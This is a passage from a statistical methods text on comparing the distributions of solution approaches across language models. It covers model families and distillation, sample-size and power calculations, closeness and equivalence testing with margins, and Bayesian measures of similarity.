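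To show that family matters, differences between families must be larger than differences within them. The 32-billion-parameter Distill-R1 differed more from two models by other developers, QwQ-32B and s1.1-32B, with values of d up to 0.46. But QwQ and s1.1, which come from different developers, were about as close to each other as Distill-R1 models of different sizes were. Their d was at most 0.09 in 17 of 18 comparisons. The reported d for the eighteenth is 0.35, but this entry appears to be a copying error because it repeats the figures for Distill-R1 and QwQ. The study's other tables give shares of 4.3% for QwQ and 2.8% for s1.1 on that comparison.

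Models with the same parent can also differ far more than any of these. Lee, Kim and colleagues trained two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Distill-R1 on mathematics problems, one on multiple-choice problems and the other on free-form problems. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 84.1% of the multiple-choice version's solutions fell on one side of the contrast between top-down and bottom-up, compared with 13.1% of the free-form version's (d = 1.58). Both versions belong to the same family if a family includes everything built from the same weights.

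These labels describe style across a whole benchmark, so the results are only indirect evidence about routes. Two solutions to the cube problem could both be top-down, for example, while one uses a bijection and the other uses casework.

### Distillation across developers

Family boundaries are hard to draw partly because of distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. For example, DeepSeek made the 32-billion-parameter Distill-R1 by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1. Distill-R1 could be grouped with the Qwen models by its weights, with DeepSeek-R1 by its training data, or with DeepSeek's models by its developer. QwQ-32B and s1.1-32B also started from Qwen models, so comparisons among the three are between related models, even though three different organisations released them.

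Where the analyst draws the family boundaries can change the result. Putting C in A's family and D in B's would have lowered F for the cube problem from 8.6 to 3.9. The analyst should therefore assign families from documented origins before looking at the routes. With enough models, the hierarchy can include separate effects for parent weights and for the model that supplied the training solutions. Separating these effects requires models that share one of these origins but not the other.

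Models may be connected in ways that published information does not reveal. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the roughly 3,100 problems that both got wrong, differing on about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two. Agreement this close suggests some undisclosed connection, but it does not show whether the models share weights, training data or something else.

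An undisclosed connection of this kind affects what a small family effect means. If B's family was trained on solutions written by A's, its models could have inherited a similar route distribution. A hierarchical model would correctly estimate little variation between the families, but that would not be evidence that separately trained models arrive at the same routes.

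## How many samples and problems are needed

The choice of thirty samples per model on the cube problem was arbitrary, and thirty is too few. If the observed shares were the true ones, Pearson's test would miss the difference between A and B almost half the time. An analyst can calculate this miss rate before collecting data by assuming a size for the difference.

### Power on one problem

If two models share a route distribution, Pearson's statistic averages about one for each degree of freedom. If they differ, it approximately follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which lies further to the right. The noncentrality parameter λ measures how far the average moves. With n samples from each model,

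λ = n Σ (p − q)²/(p + q),

which is the value the statistic would take if the counts matched the true shares exactly. Power is the probability that a draw from this distribution exceeds the test's critical value, which is 5.99 for three routes at the 5% level.

For the cube problem, the sum is 0.09/0.9 + 0.04/0.8 + 0.01/0.3 = 0.183. With two degrees of freedom, 80% power requires λ = 9.63, which means 9.63/0.183, or about 53 samples per model. With 20 samples per model, λ is 3.7 and the power is about 40%. With 30 samples the power is 54%, and 90% power requires about 70 samples. The sample-size program described in *artbin* solves the same kind of equation for clinical trials, iterating where necessary.

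Edwards, Haynes and colleagues (2005), in *Power and sample size calculations in the presence of phenotype errors*, checked this approximation for genetic studies that compare two groups of people. They tested 128 combinations of settings for each of two table sizes, 3 and 10 categories. The calculated power typically differed from simulated power by 0.001, and never by more than 0.012. Route data has similar numbers of categories, but each group in their tests had at least 500 people, so the approximation may be less accurate with 20 or 30 samples.

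The figure of 53 is probably too low, because it is correct only if the true shares equal the observed ones. On average, Pearson's statistic equals λ plus the degrees of freedom, so the observed 5.5 suggests a λ of about 3.5 at thirty samples. That would raise the requirement to 83 samples per model. Planning for the smallest difference that would matter is safer than planning for the difference seen in a small pilot study.

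### Smaller differences and more routes

Halving every difference between the models' shares, while keeping their average the same, divides λ by four. Detecting a difference half as large on the cube problem would therefore take about 210 samples per model.

For a given total variation distance d, λ is at least 2nd². A sample size based on this minimum is large enough for any pair of models at that distance, as long as the chi-squared approximation holds. The table shows this sample size per model for 80% power at the 5% level.

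| Total variation distance | 2 routes | 3 routes | 4 routes | 10 routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44 | 54 | 61 | 87 |
| 0.2 | 99 | 121 | 137 | 196 |
| 0.1 | 393 | 482 | 546 | 783 |

Some differences take far fewer samples to detect than the table implies. With two routes, detecting a difference of two percentage points in one route's share takes about 770 samples per model when the shares are 1% and 3%, but about 9,500 when they are 40% and 42%.

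Extra samples from one model only partly make up for a shortage from the other. With n₁ and n₂ samples, the n in the formula becomes roughly 2n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂), which is always less than twice the smaller sample size. Testing several problems separately also raises the number of samples needed for each. With a Bonferroni correction for twenty problems, the cube problem would need about 95 samples per model instead of 53.

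Labelling errors increase the number of samples needed. If a judge mislabels 10% of the solutions, with the errors split evenly between the two wrong routes, λ falls from 0.183 to 0.133 per sample and the number of samples needed rises from 53 to 73. Edwards and colleagues cite earlier work on errors in sorting people by genotype, where each percentage point added to the sum of the error rates typically required 2–8% more people. Mistaking a common genotype for a rare one generally increased the number needed more than the reverse. This suggests first checking the solutions that the judge assigns to rare routes.

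### What the theory of closeness testing adds

Computer scientists have studied how the requirement grows when there are very many categories. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, proved that telling two equal distributions from two that are at least ε apart takes a number of samples proportional to

max(K^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), K^(1/2)/ε²).

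Here K is the number of categories, and ε is the sum over all categories of the absolute difference between the two models' probabilities. This is twice the total variation distance, so ε is 0.6 for the cube problem.

The second term is larger when ε is below K^(−1/4), which is 0.76 for three routes and 0.56 for ten. In that range, halving ε quadruples the required samples, while doubling the number of routes multiplies them by only about 1.4. The first term is larger for large differences spread across many routes.

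With 1,000 routes and ε = 0.6, the bound is about 200 samples before multiplying by the unknown constant. Estimating one such distribution to the same accuracy takes a number of samples proportional to K/ε², which is about 2,800 here. A test can use fewer samples than there are routes because it only has to compare how often samples match within a model and between models, without estimating any route's probability.

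Suppose model A uses 500 routes equally often, and model B uses 500 other routes equally often. A hundred samples from each model would miss at least 400 of that model's routes. On average, they would still include about ten pairs within each model that share a route, and no such pairs between the models. If both models used the same 500 routes, about twenty of the 10,000 pairs with one sample from each model would share a route on average.

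The test that achieves the bound is close to Pearson's. With equal sample sizes, Pearson's statistic is the sum of (x − y)²/(x + y) over the observed routes, where x and y are the two models' counts. Chan and colleagues subtract 1 for each observed route, so a route that appears only once contributes nothing. For the cube problem, this gives 5.5 − 3 = 2.5. Shuffling the model labels never changes the number of observed routes, so a permutation test gives the same p-value with either statistic.

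The bound describes how the required sample size scales but does not give a usable number. For the cube problem, the formula gives 4.8, compared with the 53 calculated above. The theorem leaves the constants unspecified and guarantees only a two-thirds probability of a correct decision. It also covers the hardest pair of distributions for each K and ε, which may look nothing like real route data.

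*Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2020) extends the bound to any error probability δ. Repeating a test and taking the majority decision is a simple way to make it more reliable, but it multiplies the samples needed by a factor proportional to log(1/δ). The paper gives a test that needs fewer samples, because the two terms that depend on K grow only with the cube root and the square root of log(1/δ). Correcting for multiple tests can therefore require fewer samples than it would with repetition.

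### Dividing samples among problems

For a claim about average route frequencies, the number of problems usually matters more than the number of samples per problem. Take a category that means the same thing on every problem, such as casework, and let a and b be the probabilities that models A and B use it on a given problem. The true difference a − b varies across problems with variance V_B. The observed difference also contains sampling error, which has variance [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)]/m when each model is sampled m times per problem. Let V_W be the average of a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) over problems.

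The sampling error averages zero on every problem, so it is uncorrelated with the true difference and the two variances add. Averaging over I independently chosen problems divides their sum by I:

variance of the average difference = (V_B + V_W/m)/I.

Suppose V_B is 0.04, so the true differences have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and V_W is 0.42.

| Problems | Samples per model on each | Total samples per model | Standard error |
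|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.064 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.050 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.048 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.047 |

With twenty problems, the standard error would still be 0.045 even with unlimited sampling. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) derives the same formula for a distance between models based on the probabilities they give to fixed texts. It concludes that one response per prompt is best when the total number of responses is fixed and new prompts require no extra resources.

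*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares ways of allocating a fixed number of calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Adding new problems stopped reducing the error once none were left to add. The paper's alternative is to choose at each budget level between more problems, more wordings of the prompt and more repetitions. Different wordings matter if the conclusion is supposed to hold beyond one prompt, because repeated samples under one wording don't show how the model behaves under others.

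Miller turns the variance formula into a sample-size calculation. Detecting an average difference δ with 80% power at the 5% level requires about 7.85(V_B + V_W/m)/δ² problems. With the variances above, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points requires 65 problems with ten samples per model on each, 197 with two, or 362 with one. In Miller's own example, on accuracy over 198 problems, going from one sample to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

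Repetition helped so much there because most of the variance lay within problems. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that when two models' accuracy is compared on the same problems, random sampling usually adds more noise than the choice of problems. Route frequencies could behave differently, since two models may differ greatly in how often they use a route on a particular problem.

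The advice reverses for testing whether the models are equal on every tested problem, where concentrating the samples on fewer problems can give more power. Suppose the difference on each problem is half as large as on the cube problem, the labels are specific to each problem, and there are 200 samples per model. The test that sums Pearson's statistics has a power of about 78% with all 200 samples on one problem, 50% with 40 on each of 5 problems, and 26% with 10 on each of 20. The total λ stays the same, but each extra problem adds two degrees of freedom and therefore more noise. Using a single problem is still risky, because the models might happen to agree on it.

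For the claim about families, neither more samples nor more problems can overcome the limit set by having few models per family.

### When problems are expensive

A new problem is rarely free in a study of routes. Someone may have to read a batch of solutions, write a list of routes and settle the borderline cases before labelling can start. Suppose each new problem costs c times as much as one more labelled sample from both models. A study with I problems then costs I(c + m), so for a fixed budget the variance is proportional to

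(V_B + V_W/m)(c + m) = cV_B + V_W + mV_B + cV_W/m.

Only the last two terms depend on m. One rises with m and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

m = √(c × V_W/V_B).

With the variances above and a cost ratio of 10, this is √105, or about 10 samples per model on each problem. With a ratio of 100, it is about 32. At a ratio of 10, using 5 or 20 samples instead of 10 raises the variance by less than 15%, but using only one triples it.

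*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) studies a similar choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between responses. It also favours more prompts when all costs are equal, and more responses per prompt when starting a new prompt is expensive. Under its simpler rule, the number of responses per prompt grows with the two-thirds power of the cost ratio instead of the square root, because the rule does not separate variation between prompts from variation within them.

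Some analyses need at least two samples per model on each problem, even when new problems are freely available. The corrected squared distance and the Morisita–Horn overlap both require an estimate of self-agreement, which comes from comparing pairs of samples from the same model on the same problem. Two samples give only one pair, so the estimate for each problem is very noisy, but it is unbiased and can be averaged over many problems.

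Two samples are also the minimum for estimating V_W. The analyst can then estimate V_B by subtracting V_W/m from the variance of the observed differences across problems. Small pilots leave V_B very uncertain. If twenty problems with ten samples each gave an observed variance of 0.082, the estimate of V_B would be 0.04, but its 95% interval would run from about 0.005 to 0.13, even if V_W were known exactly and the differences were normally distributed.

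### Planning by simulation

Formulas become awkward when a study combines labelling errors, correlated samples and unusual tests. Simulation handles them together.

1. Choose the claim, the test and the smallest difference worth detecting.
2. For each simulated problem, draw both models' route probabilities. Their averages should differ by the chosen amount. Take their spread across problems, and the correlation between the two models, from pilot data.
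3. Draw a route for each sample. If several samples will share an opening or a worked example, make their routes depend on a common draw.
4. Replace each route with the label a judge might give it, using the judge's estimated error rates. Use separate rates for each model if they differ.
5. Analyse the labels exactly as planned for the real data, including any merging of rare routes and any correction for multiple tests.
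6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 at least 1,000 times. The proportion of rejections estimates the power, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points when the power is 80%.
7. Repeat everything with no true difference to check the rate of false rejections, then vary the least certain assumptions.

Chandrahas includes a simpler simulation in *evalci*, where one parameter sets the fraction of problems on which shared difficulty links the two models' results. It simulates only whether answers are right or wrong, so analysts would have to extend it to compare solution routes.

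Suppose A uses casework in 45% of its samples on average and B in 35%. The intraclass correlation is 0.12, and the two models' probabilities have a correlation of 0.3 across problems, which gives almost exactly the variances used above. The judge mislabels 10% of casework solutions and 10% of the others. The test is a t-test on the per-problem differences, and the analyst starts with the 65 problems and ten samples from Miller's formula. Because the design is simple, the simulation's results can be predicted from the variance formula and the t-distribution, and the table gives those predictions.

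| Problems | Samples per model on each | Assumptions | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 10 | Perfect labels | 79% |
| 65 | 10 | 10% labelling error | 67% |
| 90 | 10 | 10% labelling error | 81% |
| 65 | 18 | 10% labelling error | 81% |
| 90 | 10 | As above, intraclass correlation 0.5 | 52% |
| 90 | 10 | As above, but two openings per problem fix the routes | 43% |

The fifth row keeps the labelling error and changes only the intraclass correlation, which returns to 0.12 in the sixth. Labelling errors reduce the original design's power by 12 points. Adding either 25 problems or 8 samples per existing problem restores that power, and at a cost ratio of 10 the two options cost almost the same.

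Stronger preferences on individual problems reduce the power to 52% because the models mostly do not share them. If the correlation between the models' probabilities were 0.8 instead of 0.3, the power would be 84%. The worst case in the table is when each model writes only two openings per problem and continues each five times.

Step 7 can also reveal false differences that arise when the judge misreads one model's solutions more often than the other's. Suppose models A and B both use casework 40% of the time on average, but the judge misses 10% of A's casework and 20% of B's. With ten samples on each problem, the test would reject equality about 30% of the time with 90 problems and 76% of the time with 300, instead of 5%.

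## Showing that two models are alike

Pearson's test did not reject equality for the cube problem, but with only thirty samples per model it could easily have missed a real difference, so the result does not show that A and B are alike. Collecting more data would not be enough, because two separately trained models probably differ at least slightly on any problem, and a large enough sample would make even a slight difference statistically significant. To show that the models are alike, the analyst has to choose the largest difference that still counts as alike and then rule out anything larger.

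Researchers often don't state in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none stated such a limit. Gao and colleagues tested for exact equality, so the 20 commercial services that their test did not flag may still have differed from the weights Meta released.

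### Testing against a margin

The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the models differ by at least a chosen amount, called the equivalence margin. The margin is the largest difference that the analyst will still call "the same". The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), tests whether the difference is below the positive margin and whether it is above the negative one, each at the 5% level. Both tests reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between the negative and positive margins. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test uses one end of it and leaves 5% beyond that end.

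Suppose A uses the bijection in 52 of 100 samples and B in 47 of 100. The difference is 0.05, with a standard error of √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) = 0.071, so the 90% interval is

0.05 ± 1.645 × 0.071, or about −0.07 to 0.17.

An ordinary test finds no significant difference between the models (p = 0.48), but the interval for the difference in shares extends well beyond a margin of 0.10, so the analyst cannot call the models equivalent either. With 100 samples per model, the interval is 0.23 wide, which is too wide to fit between −0.10 and 0.10 even if the observed shares were identical. An interval narrow enough to fit requires at least 136 samples per model.

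If the true difference is zero, chance can push the interval past the margin on either side. For 80% power, the probability of this has to be 10% on each side, which requires

n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.645 + 1.282)²/0.10² ≈ 428 samples per model.

Singh uses 0.84 in place of 1.282, which would give a sample size of 309 here. This allows a 20% chance of failure on each side, so the sample sizes in Singh's tables give about 60% power instead of the stated 80%.

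Halving the margin from 0.10 to 0.05 quadruples the requirement to about 1,710 samples from each model. A true difference close to the margin also increases the requirement. If the models differ by 0.05, showing that they differ by less than 0.10 takes about 1,230 samples from each.

A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether each model's accuracy in the two languages differed by less than 10 percentage points. Four models had significant differences, but none exceeded 4.8 points, and all four passed the equivalence test.

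Labelling errors are more dangerous in an equivalence test than in a test for differences, because they can make different models look alike. If the judge mislabels 15% of solutions of either kind, a true difference of 0.14 looks like 0.10. The analyst has to correct the labels or shrink the margin by the same factor, from 0.10 to 0.07. The smaller margin raises the number of samples needed from 428 to about 870. Merging routes can also hide a difference, so a claim of equivalence holds only for the list of routes used.

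Averages can hide differences between problems as well. Singh compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 combinations of model and benchmark. In 145 of them the two had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different problems right. To show that A and B are alike on every tested problem, an analyst has to run an equivalence test on each one and claim success only if all of them pass. This needs no correction for multiple testing, but it takes many samples. With twenty problems, one route tested on each and no true differences, 80% power overall requires about 880 samples per model on every problem.

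### Bounding the distance between whole distributions

To compare whole route distributions, the analyst can compute an upper confidence bound on the total variation distance and check whether it is below the margin. Total variation is the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any set of routes. A simple bound is therefore the largest value, across all sets, of the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors. In large samples this is at least a 95% bound, because the calculation includes the set on which the models truly differ most.

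With three routes, checking each route separately is enough. For the original cube counts, the bijection gives 0.30 + 1.645 × 0.122 = 0.50, casework gives 0.40 and inclusion–exclusion gives 0.25. The bound is the largest of these, 0.50, and the thirty samples from each model cannot show that A and B are closer than that.

This bound tends to be too high when the models are alike, because it is based on whichever routes happened to differ most in the samples. Suppose two identical models each use ten routes equally often. With 428 samples each, their observed total variation distance would average 0.08, which leaves almost no room for sampling error below a margin of 0.10. Subtracting 0.08 would overcorrect when the models really differ, making them look alike.

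A distance cannot be negative, so when the true distance is near zero, its estimates are skewed rather than normally distributed. The usual formula for a confidence interval then fails, and the bootstrap can fail too. *Improved small-sample inference for functions of parameters in the k-sample multinomial problem* (2024) tested bootstrap intervals for the Bhattacharyya coefficient, another measure of overlap between distributions. In small and moderate samples, these intervals contained the true value far less often than they should. The paper's own intervals avoided this problem but were wide in small samples.

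Bastian, Dette and Koletzko (2023), in *Testing equivalence of multinomial distributions*, offer a test that works for total variation:

1. Calculate the observed distance between the two models.
2. Among all pairs of distributions exactly one margin apart, find the pair that makes the observed counts most probable. If the observed distance is already at or above the margin, use the observed shares instead.
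3. Simulate many data sets of the same size from this pair and calculate the distance in each.
4. Conclude that the models are equivalent if the observed distance is smaller than all but 5% of the simulated ones.

The simulated distances also contain sampling noise, so the comparison largely corrects for the bias. The guarantee holds in large samples, and the test is somewhat conservative when some routes have the same probability in both models. Bastian and colleagues state their margin as the sum of the absolute differences in route probabilities, so a total variation margin of 0.10 corresponds to 0.20 on their scale.

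Stefan Wellek's textbook on equivalence testing uses Euclidean distance, which is easier to handle mathematically. *EQUIVNONINF* (Wellek and Ziegler, 2021) provides the book's programs for R, including one that calculates the exact power of a test for a single route. A Euclidean margin is hard to interpret when there are many routes. For example, two models that each spread their solutions evenly over 200 routes, with no routes in common, are only 0.10 apart.

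With many problems, the analyst can avoid the bias by averaging the corrected squared distance over them. The analyst then calculates an upper bound U on this average from how much the distance varies between problems. If each problem has at most K routes, the average total variation distance is at most ½√(KU). With three routes, showing that the average total variation distance is below 0.10 requires a U below about 0.013.

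None of this would work on the full text of solutions. Hore and Barber (2026), in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, prove that for continuous data, any 95% upper bound on the total variation distance that is valid for all distributions must equal 1 at least 95% of the time. Samples from continuous distributions never repeat, so the samples can't rule out that the two distributions have nothing in common. Long solutions hardly ever repeat word for word either, so the analyst faces much the same problem until a judge sorts them into routes.

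### The price of tolerance

Computer scientists study a related problem called tolerant testing. The aim is to tell two distributions that are at most ε₁ apart from two that are at least ε₂ apart, where both distances are sums of absolute differences. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, show that with K routes, the number of samples needed is proportional to

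max(K^(2/3)/ε₂^(4/3), K^(1/2)/ε₂²) + K × max(ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)²),

except that the second part may be too high by a factor of up to log K. The first part is the requirement for testing exact equality. The second is the price of allowing small differences, and it grows almost in proportion to the number of routes.

A test of exact equality can use the squared distance, which the analyst can estimate from matches alone. Once the analyst allows some difference between the models, the squared distance can mislead. Suppose two models differ by 0.05 on each of two common routes and agree on all the others. Their total variation distance is 0.05 and their squared distance is 0.005. Two other models differ by 0.0006 on each of 1,000 routes, so their total variation distance is 0.30 and their squared distance is 0.00036. A test based on matches would wrongly rank the second pair as more alike. To rank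 the pairs correctly, the analyst needs to know much more about the individual routes, most of which appear rarely.

The table compares two sample sizes per model, both assuming 80% power. The first is the number of samples needed to detect a total variation distance of 0.10 in the hardest case. The second is the number needed to show that the distance is below 0.10 when the models are identical, using the upper bound described above with all routes equally common.

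| Routes | To detect a distance of 0.10 | To show a distance below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 393 | 428 |
| 3 | 482 | about 500 |
| 10 | 783 | about 1,000 |
| 100 | about 2,000 | about 5,100 |

Showing that two models are alike takes a modest number of samples when there are only a handful of routes. With 100 routes, a better method than this simple bound might need fewer samples, but the theorem limits how much any method could reduce the sample size as the number of routes grows.

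*Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2025) describes how tolerance affects the difficulty of comparing one sampled distribution with a known one. With n samples, a tolerance of up to about 1/√n makes the test no harder than testing for an exact match. Larger tolerances make it steadily harder, until it is as hard as estimating the distance between the two distributions.

### Choosing the margin

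The result can depend on the margin. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared eight models with people in a housing survey. No model matched the human result within 0.10 points on the support scale, one did within 0.15 or 0.20, and two did within 0.25. An analyst who sets the margin after seeing the intervals can therefore often choose the conclusion. *PRISM* (2026) adopted a reviewer's suggested margin of 7 percentage points after the results were known, and rightly labels that analysis exploratory.

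One way to justify a margin is to measure how much a model's outputs vary when only its sampling settings or prompts change. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) does this for the toxicity of Llama 3 8B's responses. It sets the tolerance at 0.0038, the distance between the model's outputs under two sampling settings, and its test flagged all five fine-tuned versions. For translation quality, it uses 0.0072, the distance between outputs from prompts with and without worked examples. The null hypothesis is that the distance is within the tolerance, so the test can show that a model has changed, but passing it does not prove that the model is unchanged.

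For the cube problem, the analyst could set the margin by comparing A's routes under two wordings, or in two releases of the model. The analyst would have to remove sampling noise from the measured distance, because otherwise a smaller study would get a wider margin. The variation may also be too large to give a useful margin. Removing one hint from ModeBench's prompt noticeably changed the variety of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions, and with a margin that wide, models with quite different preferences could pass as alike.

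Variation among several models is a weaker basis for the margin. *Relative Bias* (2025) sets its margin at a multiple of the standard deviation across a group of baseline models. The analyst chooses the multiple, and a more varied group gives a wider margin. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) instead uses variation among human annotators, which at least reflects differences that people already accept.

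A margin based on a decision is easier to defend. Suppose someone wants to check A's solution against a second one, hoping that a different route will expose a mistake. A second sample from A takes a different route 56% of the time, and a sample from B does so 65% of the time. The gain from using B is A's self-agreement minus the cross-model agreement, Σ p(p − q). This gain is at most the total variation distance times the difference between A's largest and smallest shares, which is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If a gain of less than 5 percentage points would not justify using a second model, the margin is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.10. The argument covers only routes, since two solutions by different routes can still misread the problem in the same way.

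Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that analysts should report the smallest margin that the data support, because they can rarely justify one fixed in advance. For the 52 and 47 bijections this is about 0.17, which readers can compare with whatever difference matters to them. Critics object that the data always support a margin chosen this way, and that an identical repeat of the study would support it only about half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that the bound is still correct 95% of the time, which is what decision-makers need. Their argument is convincing as long as the analyst fixes the confidence level beforehand. Choosing the level after looking at the bounds would break the ordinary guarantee, though Koobs and Koning also construct bounds that allow it.

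### Bayesian statements of sameness

A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that two models are alike, which neither a p-value nor a confidence interval does. The analyst chooses a prior for the models' route probabilities, updates it with the counts, and reports the posterior probability that the difference lies within the margin. The analyst can also compute a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if the models are exactly equal divided by the probability of the data if they differ. The table shows both results for the 52 and 47 bijections, with a margin of 0.10.

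| Prior when the models may differ | Probability within the margin, before the data | After the data | Bayes factor for exact equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each share uniform between 0 and 1 | 19% | 75% | 4.5 |
| Difference normal around 0, standard deviation 0.10 | 68% | 87% | 1.5 |

The main objection to the posterior probability is that it can depend heavily on the prior. Under the second prior, the models were probably alike before any sampling. Uniform priors over all possible distributions favour a difference. With ten routes, they imply an average total variation distance of 0.47 before any data. A hierarchical model that pulls its estimates towards a common profile favours similarity. The analyst should therefore report the probability both before and after the data, under more than one prior. The posterior probability also needs a margin, which is difficult to choose.

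The Bayes factor doesn't require a margin, but it is even more sensitive to the prior. The uniform prior puts probability on large differences that fit the data poorly, which makes exact equality look better by comparison.

Two different models are also unlikely to have exactly equal distributions. Suppose their true shares for a route are 0.51 and 0.49, and the observed shares match them. With uniform priors and 1,000 samples per model, the Bayes factor favours equality by about 12 to 1. With 100,000 samples per model, it favours a difference by more than a trillion to one. The true difference is 0.02 in both cases, which may be too small to matter.

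A Bayes factor can test whether the difference between two models lies within the margin, rather than whether the models are exactly equal. It divides the odds that the difference is within the margin after seeing the data by the odds before. For the 52 and 47 bijections, the odds rise by a factor of about 13 under the uniform prior but only 3 under the normal prior.
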